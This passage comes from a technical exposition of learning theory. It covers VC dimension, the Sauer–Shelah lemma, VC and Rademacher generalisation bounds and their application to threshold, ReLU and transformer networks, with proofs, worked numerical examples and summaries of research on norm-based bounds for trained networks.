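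A threshold neuron with $n$ inputs therefore has $d=n+1$. Restricting the inputs to bits doesn't change this, because the neuron still shatters the set containing the all-zero string and the $n$ strings with a single 1. The bias sets the label of the all-zero string, and each weight then sets the label of one other string.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The VC dimension describes only the sets that a class can label freely, but it also limits the number of labellings on larger sets. The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that a class with VC dimension $d$ satisfies

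$$\Pi_H(m)\le\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{m}{k}\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d,$$

where the second inequality requires $m\ge d\ge 1$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a version in 1971, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972. Shelah also credited Micha Perles.

The simplest proof establishes the stronger result that the number of labellings a class produces on a set $S$ is at most the number of subsets of $S$ that it shatters (counting the empty set). It uses induction on the size of $S$. Remove one point $x$, and let $Y_0$ be the set of labellings that the class produces on the remaining points. Let $Y_1$ be the set of labellings in $Y_0$ that the class can extend to $x$ with both labels. The number of labellings of $S$ is then $|Y_0|+|Y_1|$.

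By the induction hypothesis, the class shatters at least $|Y_0|$ subsets that do not contain $x$, and the labellings in $Y_1$ shatter at least $|Y_1|$ subsets $B$ of the remaining points. The class also shatters each $B \cup \{x\}$, because each labelling in $Y_1$ can be extended with either label of $x$. These sets all contain $x$, so they were not counted before, and the class shatters at least $|Y_0|+|Y_1|$ subsets in total. The lemma follows because a class with VC dimension $d$ shatters no subset with more than $d$ points, and the sum counts all subsets with at most $d$ points.

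The simpler form comes from multiplying the $k$-th term by $(m/d)^{d-k}$, which is at least 1. The sum is then at most $(m/d)^d(1+d/m)^m$, and $(1+d/m)^m\le e^d$.

The growth function can therefore behave in only two ways. If $d$ is infinite, it equals $2^m$ for every $m$. If $d$ is finite, it equals $2^m$ up to $m=d$ and afterwards grows no faster than a polynomial of degree $d$. A class with $d=10$ has a capacity of at most 81 bits on 1,000 inputs, although there are $2^{1000}$ ways to label them.

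This bound is the best possible in terms of $m$ and $d$ alone, because the class of all labellings with at most $d$ ones attains the sum exactly. Other classes can produce fewer labellings. For a threshold neuron with $n$ inputs, Cover's count is smaller than the sum by $\binom{m-1}{n+1}$. For 1,000 points in the plane, the base-2 logarithm of Cover's count is 19.9 bits, compared with 27.3 bits for the sum.

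### Capacity and VC dimension

If the input domain $X$ is finite, applying the lemma to the whole domain relates VC dimension to capacity:

$$d\le C\le\log_2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{|X|}{k}\le d\log_2\frac{e|X|}{d}.$$

The first inequality holds because a class needs at least $2^d$ different functions to label $d$ points in every way.

Capacity can lie at or near either end of this range. The class of all functions on $d$ points has $2^d$ functions, so $C=d$, the lower end. A threshold neuron on $n$ bits is close to the upper end. It has $d=n+1$ and $|X|=2^n$, so the upper bound is $n^2$ to leading order, and by Zuev's law so is the capacity. For $n=20$, the VC dimension is 21, the capacity is between 190 and 340 bits, and the sum of binomials gives an upper bound of 355 bits. The neuron can label at most 21 points freely, but it can do this for many different sets of 21 points, and covering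 all of these sets takes far more functions than covering one.

For inputs of $n$ bits and $d\ge 3$, the upper bound is at most $nd$. Capacity therefore determines VC dimension to within a factor of $n$, and results about one apply to the other up to that factor.

The multiplexing construction behind the capacity formula, for example, produces a shattered set. In $A(20,100,1)$, the selector bits can give each of the 100 hidden neurons its own copy of the 14 strings that a neuron with 13 inputs shatters. Each neuron labels its copy independently of the others, so the network shatters 1,400 input strings.

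The lemma also connects VC dimension to the number of randomly labelled examples that a network can fit. Ji and Psaltis (1991), in *The VC-Dimension versus the Statistical Capacity of Multilayer Networks*, prove that this "statistical capacity" is a lower bound on the VC dimension, up to a constant factor. For example, if a class can produce at least half of all labellings of some $m$ points, the sum of binomials up to $d$ must be at least $2^{m-1}$, which requires $d\ge(m-1)/2$. A threshold neuron can produce exactly half of the labellings of $2(n+1)$ points, so its VC dimension must be at least $n+1$, which is the exact value. Ji and Psaltis use the relationship to study networks whose weights can take only two values. They find that a single such neuron has a VC dimension proportional to its number of inputs, and that a network with one hidden layer has a VC dimension of at most order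 $W$.

### The generalisation bound

The proof of the finite-class bound adds up the probability of a misleading sample over every function in $H$. Grouping functions by their labels on the sample doesn't immediately extend the proof to infinite classes, because two functions that agree on the sample can have very different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by replacing the true error with the error on a second sample.

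Let $S'$ be a "ghost" sample of $m$ further examples from the same distribution. If some function's training error differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$, its error on $S'$ is probably close to its true error, so its errors on the two samples probably differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. This conditional probability is at least one half if $m\varepsilon^2\ge 2$. The probability that some function's training and true errors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most twice the probability that some function's errors on the two samples differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

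Only $2m$ inputs now matter, and the class can label them in at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ ways. Pair each example in $S$ with one in $S'$, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two. Swapping does not affect the probabilities, because all the examples come independently from the same distribution. For any one labelling, the difference between the two errors is an average of $m$ independent terms between $-1$ and 1, each with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$. The union bound over the labellings gives

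$$P\big(\text{some }h\in H\text{ has a gap above }\varepsilon\big)\le 4\,\Pi_H(2m)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The growth function has replaced $|H|$, at the cost of worse constants. With the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class has a gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For a threshold neuron with 1,000 binary inputs, a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, the VC bound is 26 percentage points. The finite-class bound, using the neuron's capacity of about 990,000 bits, is 59 points. With only 20 binary inputs, the finite-class bound is tighter, at 1.1 points against 4.6, because there are about a million possible combinations of input values and the VC bound has larger constants. If the inputs are real numbers, only the VC bound applies.

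More careful proofs remove the logarithm and show that a sample of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep every gap below $\varepsilon$. If the learner makes no training errors, a sample of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ is enough to keep its true error below $\varepsilon$.

### How many examples a learner needs

A class that shatters $2m$ inputs is as hard to learn from $m$ examples as the birthday class. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the shattered set and labelled by coin tosses, the learner's expected error is again at least 1/4.

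Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved a sharper result in the 1980s. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, apply it to neural networks. For $\varepsilon\le 1/8$, take any learner that uses fewer than

$$\frac{d-1}{32\varepsilon}$$

examples. There is some distribution, with labels that a function in the class fits perfectly, for which the learner has at least a 1% chance of ending with a true error above $\varepsilon$. Such a distribution can put most of its probability on a single point of a shattered set and share the rest, an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, among the other points. The learner then seldom sees the points whose labels it needs.

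Together, the upper and lower bounds show that a hypothesis class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable, a notion Valiant introduced in 1984, if and only if its VC dimension $d$ is finite. PAC learning requires a sample size that works for every distribution, and none exists when $d$ is infinite. When $d$ is finite, any learner that minimises training error succeeds, given enough examples.

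I think the phrase "for every distribution" matters as much as the dimension itself. The lower bound applies to a distribution constructed to make learning hard, and a class with a large VC dimension may be much easier to learn on real data.

### Threshold networks

Baum and Haussler bound the growth function of a network by ordering its neurons so that each receives only the network's inputs and the outputs of earlier neurons. On $m$ fixed inputs, the first neuron can produce a limited number of labellings. Once its labelling is fixed, the same argument applies to the next neuron, and so on. The network's growth function is therefore at most the product of its neurons' growth functions. For $N$ threshold neurons with $W$ weights in total, including biases, the Sauer–Shelah lemma turns this into

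$$\Pi_H(m)\le\left(\frac{Nem}{W}\right)^W,\qquad d\le 2W\log_2(eN).$$

Unlike the bound $C\le n_1W$, this does not depend on the number of inputs except through $W$, and it holds for real-valued inputs.

For a lower bound, Baum and Haussler use a "slicing" construction to show that a single hidden layer of $k$ neurons shatters about $kn$ points in general position. For any labelling, the construction divides the points with the less common label into groups of $n$. The hyperplane through each group contains no other points, so two hidden neurons can mark out a thin slab around it. The output neuron then detects whether a point lies in any of the slabs.

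For $A(20,100,1)$ with real-valued inputs, slicing gives a VC dimension of at least 2,000. The formula above gives an upper bound of 35,660, which drops to about 25,600 if the growth-function inequality is solved directly. The resulting bounds on sample size are much further apart. Baum and Haussler's theorem guarantees a true error of at most 10% from a training error of at most 5% with 7.3 million examples, while their lower bound rules out only samples smaller than about 625. They regard the constant in their upper bound as an overestimate and suggest that the right number is near $W/\varepsilon$, or about 22,000 here. This agrees with the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb of ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy.

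They also consider training methods that set many weights to zero. The number of training examples needed then depends mainly on how many weights remain, and only logarithmically on how many connections the original network had. Selecting which connections to remove during training therefore doesn't require many more examples.

Maass (1994), in *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension*, settled the open question of whether the logarithm in $W\log W$ was necessary by constructing threshold networks whose VC dimension grows at this rate. His construction works for any depth of at least three, even with binary inputs. A single weight in a large network can thus add more than a constant amount to the VC dimension.

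### ReLU networks

Depth does not appear in the order $W\log W$, but it does matter for ReLUs. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of

$$WL\log(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad WL\log W.$$

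The two agree up to a constant factor unless the network has nearly as many layers as weights.

The lower bound comes from storing many labels in the digits of one weight. Suppose a network has $n$ weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ between 0 and 1, each with $r$ binary digits. Each input specifies a pair $(j,i)$, and the network outputs the $i$-th digit of $a_j$. Its first layer selects $a_j$, and later layers extract the digits in blocks. Since the digits can be chosen freely, the network shatters all $nr$ inputs. Earlier versions of this "bit extraction" technique extracted one digit at a time. Bartlett and colleagues extract several at once, which allows $r$ to be of order $L\log(W/L)$. They also prove that no version of the technique can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

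For the upper bound, they fix $m$ inputs and divide the space of weights into regions where no ReLU switches between zero and positive on any of them. Within a region, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights. Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that $m$ polynomials of degree $D$ in $W$ variables have at most $2(2emD/W)^W$ sign patterns if $m\ge W$. They apply this result to each layer in turn to count the regions, then once more to count the labellings within a region.

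Depth enters the bound for ReLU networks because a ReLU outputs a real number that still depends on all the earlier weights. A threshold neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so once those outputs are fixed, the earlier weights have no effect on later layers. In the ReLU bound, each weight is counted once for its own layer and once for each later layer, so weights near the input contribute the most.

The same calculation bounds the capacity of a ReLU network, for which Baldi and Vershynin had only a conjecture. Setting $m=2^n$, so that the sample includes every binary input, gives a capacity of at most about $nWL$. This is $L$ times the general limit $n_1W$ for threshold networks. For a version of $A(20,100,1)$ with ReLUs in its hidden layer, the detailed bound is about 65,000 bits, compared with 42,000 from the capacity formula for threshold networks.

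### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a sequence of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention layers score how relevant each position is to each other position, then average the positions' contents using weights computed from those scores. The same trained parameters apply to sequences of any length, so the VC dimension could conceivably be independent of $T$.

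*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows that the VC dimension of transformers grows only slightly with the input length $T$ under hard attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score. The VC dimension is at most of order $LW\log(TW)$, and some transformers reach order $LW\log(TW/L)$. The proof of the upper bound extends the one for ReLU networks by fixing the outcome of every comparison between two attention scores, as well as which ReLUs are positive. The number of comparisons grows with $T^3$, but only its logarithm enters the bound. With a billion weights, lengthening the input from a thousand tokens to a million raises $\log_2(TW)$ only from about 40 to 50.

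The lower bound uses the input as a lookup table whose positions list every possible labelling of $\log_2 T$ items. The weights store the position to look up, so one lookup produces about $\log_2 T$ arbitrary labels. The network repeats this lookup across its layers.

Yang and colleagues also study models that write out $T'$ intermediate tokens before their final answer. If the training data include these tokens, a learner that matches all of them needs on the order of $LW\log((T+T')W)/\varepsilon$ examples, apart from smaller factors. For some transformers, no other method can do substantially better with the same data.

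In practice, transformers use softmax attention, which computes weights with the exponential function, so their outputs are not piecewise polynomial. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove that a softmax transformer of fixed size has a VC dimension of at most order $T^4$. The attention layers compute an exponential for each pair of positions, about $T^2$ in total, and the geometric theorem used in the proof adds a term that grows with the square of that number. Their lower bound is only of order $T$, and it uses a different encoding of the positions for each function, whereas Yang and colleagues keep that encoding fixed. The two results therefore do not show that softmax attention is inherently richer than hard attention.

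Even this loose upper bound proves that transformers with infinitely precise weights have limits. Take the class of all yes-or-no functions on sequences of length $T$ over a six-symbol alphabet that depend only on how many times each symbol appears. This class can label each combination of counts freely, so its VC dimension is of order $T^5$. For long enough sequences, $T^5$ exceeds any constant multiple of $T^4$, so no transformer of fixed size can compute all of these functions.

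### One parameter with infinite VC dimension

In these examples, the VC dimension is finite and grows with the number of weights, but a class with only one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. One example is the class of functions $h_\theta(x)$ that equal 1 if $\sin(\theta x)>0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta$ is the parameter.

To see this, take the inputs $2,4,8,\dots,2^k$ and any labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$. Let $b_j=1-y_j$, and set

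$$\theta=\pi\times 0.b_1b_2\dots b_k1,$$

where the number after $\pi$ is in binary. Multiplying by $2^j$ moves the binary point $j$ places, so $\theta\cdot 2^j$ is $\pi$ times a whole number that ends in the digit $b_j$, plus a positive fraction of $\pi$. The sine is positive if the whole number is even and negative if it is odd, so the label of $2^j$ is $y_j$. For the labels 1, 0, 1, for example, $\theta=5\pi/16$, and the sines at 2, 4 and 8 are positive, negative and positive.

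The parameter stores the labels in its digits, as the weights do in bit extraction. The sine function can extract any digit in one step, while a ReLU network needs more layers to reach later digits.

Limiting the precision of the weights removes this possibility. With $b$ bits per weight, the limit on capacity is also a limit on the VC dimension:

$$d\le C\le bW.$$

With a 32-bit parameter, the sine class has a VC dimension of at most 32. The limit set by finite precision can be far below the bounds for real-valued weights. Bartlett and colleagues' construction shatters roughly 140 billion inputs with a billion weights and 100 layers, but it needs weights with about 140 binary digits. With 16-bit weights, a network with a billion weights has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion. This is still more than the number of examples in many training sets, so the VC bound is often vacuous for large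 networks.

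## Rademacher and Gaussian complexity

Rademacher complexity describes how a class behaves on the training inputs, whereas VC dimension can depend on inputs that never occur in practice. Rademacher complexity also applies to functions with real-valued outputs, such as the number a network computes before a threshold turns it into a label.

The definition is simplest with labels of $-1$ and $+1$ instead of 0 and 1. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ be independent coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class $H$ on a sample $S$ with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is

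$$R_S(H)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

where sup denotes the largest value over the class. The coin tosses act as random labels. If $h$ takes the values $\pm1$ and mislabels a fraction $e$ of them, the average inside the brackets is $1-2e$. Rademacher complexity therefore measures how well the best function in the class fits pure noise. A class with one function has complexity 0, and a class that shatters the sample has complexity 1.

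For example, let $h(x)=+1$ when $x\ge t$ and $-1$ otherwise. On three points, varying $t$ produces four of the eight labellings. If the coin tosses give one of these four, the best function fits them perfectly and scores 1. For each of the other four, the best function gets two of the three right and scores $1/3$. The complexity is the average, $2/3$. For a large sample of $m$ points, the complexity is about $1.6/\sqrt m$, or 0.0016 for a million points.

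*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a definition with an absolute value and an extra factor of 2, so its figures are about twice as large.

### From random signs to a generalisation bound

Let $R_m(H)$ be the average of $R_S(H)$ over samples of size $m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_S(h)+R_m(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

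The proof bounds the largest amount by which any function's true error exceeds its training error. Replacing one example changes this amount by at most $1/m$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to quantities with this property, shows that the amount is unlikely to exceed its mean by more than the last term of the bound.

Symmetrisation then bounds the mean. As in the VC proof, take a ghost sample $S'$. The true error of $h$ is its expected error on $S'$, and the largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest values. The mean is therefore at most the expected value of

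$$\sup_{h\in H}\big(\mathrm{err}_{S'}(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big).$$

Randomly swapping paired examples, again as in the VC proof, gives each pair's contribution a random sign $\sigma_i$ without affecting the probabilities. Writing $\ell_i(h)$ for 1 if $h$ mislabels example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\ell_i'(h)$ for the same on the ghost sample, the expected value equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\big(\ell_i'(h)-\ell_i(h)\big)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\ell_i(h).$$

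The inequality holds because the two samples contribute equally. Since $\ell_i(h)=(1-y_ih(x_i))/2$, the constant term averages to zero and the division by 2 cancels the factor of 2. Because $-\sigma_iy_i$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the right-hand side is $R_m(H)$.

The VC proof takes a union bound over all labellings, whereas the Rademacher proof keeps the expected maximum, so functions that behave almost identically add little to the bound.

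$R_m(H)$ depends on the unknown distribution, but the learner can replace it with $R_S(H)$ if the last term becomes $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. Bartlett and Mendelson show that even a single sequence of coin tosses gives a good estimate. Computing the estimate requires finding the function in $H$ that best fits the random labels. This is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes, so theorists usually derive upper bounds instead.

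### Massart's lemma

For functions with values $\pm1$, capacity gives such an upper bound:

$$R_S(H)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\cdot C(S)}{m}}.$$

This is Massart's lemma, named after Pascal Massart, with the number of labellings written as $2^{C(S)}$. To prove it, let $Z_h$ be the average $\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_ih(x_i)$. For any $\lambda>0$, the exponential of $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_h Z_h$ is at most $\mathbb{E}\max_h e^{\lambda Z_h}$, which is at most the sum of $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z_h}$ over the $2^{C(S)}$ labellings. Each term in the sum is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(2m)}$. Taking logarithms gives

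$$R_S(H)\le\frac{C(S)\ln 2}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2m},$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the lemma.

With 10,000 bits and a million examples, the complexity is at most $\sqrt{13{,}863/1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.12$. The finite-class bound for the same class was 5.9 percentage points, so the Rademacher bound is worse by a factor of two. The Rademacher bound does better when the class produces far fewer labellings of the sample than it has functions. For a threshold neuron with 1,000 inputs, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits $C(S)$ to about 11,400 bits on a million examples, and the resulting bound is 12.7 points, compared with 26 for the VC bound.

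*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) applies the lemma to a language model with fixed weights, where the learner chooses only a text prompt. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, there are at most $(T+1)^L$ prompts of up to $L$ tokens, so the complexity is at most $\sqrt{2L\ln(T+1)/m}$. For prompts of up to 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.066, regardless of the number of weights in the model.

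Massart's lemma also gives a lower bound on capacity. A class with a Rademacher complexity of 0.5 on a million examples must have a capacity of at least 180,000 bits on those examples.

### Large classes with small complexity

A class with a large capacity can still have a small Rademacher complexity. One example is the class of all labellings of a million inputs that contain at most 1,000 minus signs. Specifying one of them takes about 11,400 bits, so Massart's lemma gives an upper bound of 0.126 on the complexity, but the true value is 0.002. The best labelling can differ from all plus signs on only 1,000 inputs, and each label changed to match the coin tosses adds two millionths to its score. No two labellings in the class differ on more than 0.2% of the inputs. Chaining, a refinement of the union bound based on metric entropy, accounts for this similarity.

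With real-valued functions, the capacity can be infinite. Consider the linear functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ whose weight vector $w$ has length at most $M$, on inputs of length at most $B$. The weight vector that best fits the coin tosses points in the same direction as $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so

$$R_S(H)=\frac Mm\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Mm\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^m\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt m}.$$

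The first inequality holds because the coin tosses are independent, so the products of different terms average to zero when the sum is squared. With $M=10$, $B=1$ and a million examples, the complexity is at most 0.01, however many coordinates the inputs have. The class contains infinitely many functions, which usually take infinitely many different sets of values on the sample.

Thresholding the output at zero loses this advantage. Multiplying $w$ by a small number leaves every label unchanged, so a limit on its length doesn't restrict the labellings at all. A guarantee for classification therefore needs margins. The margin of a real-valued function $f$ on an example is $yf(x)$, which is positive when the sign of $f(x)$ is correct and large when it is correct by a wide distance. For a margin $\gamma$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

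$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}_{S,\gamma}(f)+\frac2\gamma R_m(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{S,\gamma}(f)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. For the linear functions above and $\gamma=1$, the middle term is 0.02. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) emphasises, a margin means little without a measure of the weights' size. Doubling the output weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, but it also doubles the weight length $M$ that the class must allow.

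### Gaussian complexity

Gaussian complexity $G_S(H)$ has the same definition, except that independent standard normal random numbers $g_1,\dots,g_m$ replace the coin tosses. For $m\ge2$, the two satisfy

$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,R_S(H)\le G_S(H)\le2\sqrt{\ln m}\;R_S(H).$$

To see why, write each normal number as a random sign times its size $|g_i|$. The average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, and replacing the sizes with their average can only lower the expected maximum, which gives the first inequality. Replacing them all with the largest of the $m$ sizes can only raise it, and the largest size averages at most $2\sqrt{\ln m}$.

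A class that shatters the sample attains the lower limit, with $R_S=1$ and $G_S\approx0.80$. The logarithm matters for the class of functions that are $\pm1$ on one training input and 0 on the others. Its Rademacher complexity is $1/m$, while its Gaussian complexity is the expected largest absolute value of $m$ standard Gaussian draws, divided by $m$. With a million inputs, the Gaussian complexity is about five times as large.

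Rademacher complexity is usually better for the final bound, because symmetrisation produces it directly and without the logarithm. Gaussian complexity is easier to use in proofs that compare complicated classes, because sums of Gaussian variables are again Gaussian and Slepian's lemma compares the expected maxima of two families of such variables using the distances between their members. Bartlett and Mendelson use the lemma for functions with several outputs. They also show that if a fixed Boolean rule combines the outputs of $k$ functions from $k$ classes, the Gaussian complexity of the result is at most twice the sum of the $k$ complexities. This applies to decision trees, for example, which combine the yes-or-no answers at their nodes.

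### Composition rules

A network alternates between weighted sums and fixed nonlinear functions such as ReLUs, and there is a rule for each.

Taking the convex hull of $H$, which adds every weighted average of its functions, leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, no matter how many functions are averaged. For any fixed coin tosses, the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the score of the best single function.

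The contraction rule covers the nonlinear functions. If a function $\varphi$ never changes by more than $c$ times the change in its input, applying it to the outputs of $H$ multiplies the complexity by at most $c$. For a ReLU, $c=1$. The proof replaces $\varphi$ with multiplication by $c$, one training input at a time. With all the coin tosses except $\sigma_i$ fixed, averaging over the two values of $\sigma_i$ gives half the largest value, over pairs $h$ and $h'$ in $H$, of their scores on the other inputs plus $\varphi(h(x_i))-\varphi(h'(x_i))$. This difference is at most $c|h(x_i)-h'(x_i)|$. Because swapping $h$ and $h'$ doesn't change the sum of their scores, the average is no larger than it would be if $\varphi$ multiplied its input by $c$.

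Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases. Each hidden neuron has a weight vector of length at most $M$, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most $A$. The weighted sum entering a hidden neuron has complexity at most $MB/\sqrt m$, and the ReLU does not increase it. The output is $A$ times a weighted average of hidden neurons with either sign, and allowing both signs costs at most a factor of 2. The complexity of the network is therefore at most

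$$\frac{2AMB}{\sqrt m}.$$

The number of hidden neurons does not appear in the bound. Bartlett and Mendelson prove a similar bound for hidden neurons whose weights have a limited sum of absolute values. Their bound depends on the number of inputs $n$ only through a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

### Deep networks

Repeating the argument layer by layer is called peeling. Each layer multiplies the bound by the size of its weights and, in the simplest version, by another factor of 2, so the bound for $L$ layers contains $2^L$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduce this factor to about $\sqrt L$ in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). They peel the layers inside an exponential, as in the proof of Massart's lemma, and then take the logarithm. The factors of 2 contribute only $\ln 2^L=L\ln2$, and a suitable choice of the exponential's parameter $\lambda$ reduces this to a square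 root.

For networks with one output, ReLU hidden layers and no biases, their bound is

$$R_S(H)\le\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\right)\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest length of an input, $L$ is the number of layers of weights, and $M_j$ is the largest allowed Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of layer $j$.

For a ReLU version of $A(20,100,1)$, the longest binary input has length $B=\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. A common way to initialise ReLU networks gives the two layers Frobenius norms of about 14.1 and 1.4, whose product is 20. With $L=2$, the factor in brackets is about 2.7. With a million examples, the complexity of the class of networks with these norms is at most 0.24, and the margin bound with $\gamma=1$ adds 0.48 to the training term.

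Each extra hidden layer of 100 neurons multiplies the product by about 14.1. With ten such layers instead of one, the bound on the complexity is about ten billion, and reducing it to 1 would take about $10^{26}$ examples.

Golowich and colleagues also derive bounds that do not depend on depth, provided that the product of the norms stays bounded. They call this assumption "quite restrictive in practice", since the product grows as $2^L$ even if every layer has a Frobenius norm of only 2. They also show that the product cannot be removed in general, because some classes with such norm limits have a complexity proportional to it.

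Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replace the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm $s_j$, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. This is never larger than the Frobenius norm and is often much smaller. Up to logarithms, their bound on the gap is

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt m}\left(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\left(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

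where $b_j$ is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors in layer $j$. The product limits how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. The last factor comes from a proof that uses metric entropy instead of peeling. The theorem can also measure $b_j$ from a reference matrix chosen in advance, so layers that stay close to it cost less.

They trained versions of AlexNet, an image classifier, on several datasets to test whether the bound rises with the difficulty of a task. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing the margins by the complexity corrected for this growth. The corrected margins were much larger on handwritten digits (MNIST) than on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10. They compared margins between tasks but did not report the numerical value of the bound.

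With the constants from the proof included, that value is vacuous for such datasets whatever the weights are. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the constants and logarithms multiply the expression above by about 6,800. If all images have the same norm, no margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,B\prod_js_j$, and each ratio $b_j/s_j$ is at least 1 when the reference matrices are zero. The bound is therefore above 20 for a network with one layer and above 480 for one with eight.

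### Bounds on trained networks

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) calculates a bound for ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, trained on the ImageNet dataset. The bound uses the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the results. This norm is never larger than the corresponding product of layer norms, and it does not change when neurons are rescaled in ways that leave the network's function unchanged. The bound was still about 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the observed error. Removing many of the network's weights reduced the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude.

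The bounds also get worse during training. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a path-norm bound was vacuous at the usual random initialisation. Shrinking the initial weights by a factor of 400 made the bound informative at the start, but it became vacuous again before the end of the first pass through the data. Penalising the path norm helped only when the penalty was so strong that the bound guaranteed nothing better than the 50% error rate of guessing.

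More data may not tighten norm-based bounds either. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) examines five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST. Both the distance of the weights from their initial values and the product of spectral norms grew with the size of the training set. This growth counteracts the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, whereas a VC bound for a fixed architecture improves with more data. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and that, in some comparisons, networks with smaller bounds even tend to generalise worse.

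Networks with one hidden layer are an exception. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) use the fact that training often moves the hidden weights only a short distance. For a network with one output, they multiply the distance each hidden neuron's weight vector has moved by the size of its output weight, then sum the products. The starting weights are independent of the training data, so the hidden layer they define is a fixed set of functions, and only the choice of output weights for it adds to the complexity. Apart from the norms, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of hidden neurons, and Lei and Xie prove a lower bound that matches it up to a constant factor. In their experiments, the upper bound stayed below 1 even for networks with far more weights than training examples.

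### Transformers

For transformers, earlier norm-based bounds contain a factor $K^L$, where $K$ reflects how much each layer can amplify errors. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce this factor by splitting each weight matrix into a low-rank part and a small remainder. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If every matrix has rank at most $r$, their bound is of order

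$$\sqrt{\frac{rLN}{m}}$$

apart from logarithms, where $N$ is the width of the layers. It assumes limits on the spectral norms and a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer. For matrices that are not close to low rank, a version of the bound based on their norms may be smaller, and the theorem allows this choice after training, separately for each matrix.

Sakai and Imaizumi found that, in a family of small trained language models called the BERT Miniatures, the main factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor in an earlier bound. The rank-based version was the best choice for every matrix in every model. They expect the bounds themselves to be vacuous at this scale.

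Using the rank-based version brings the bound close to a count of weights. If the matrices have full rank, $r=N$ and the bound becomes $N\sqrt{L/m}$. The simplified transformer has about $3N^2L$ weights, so this is the square root of the number of weights per training example, up to a constant. Low rank reduces the bound because a matrix of rank $r$ has only about $2rN$ free parameters instead of $N^2$.

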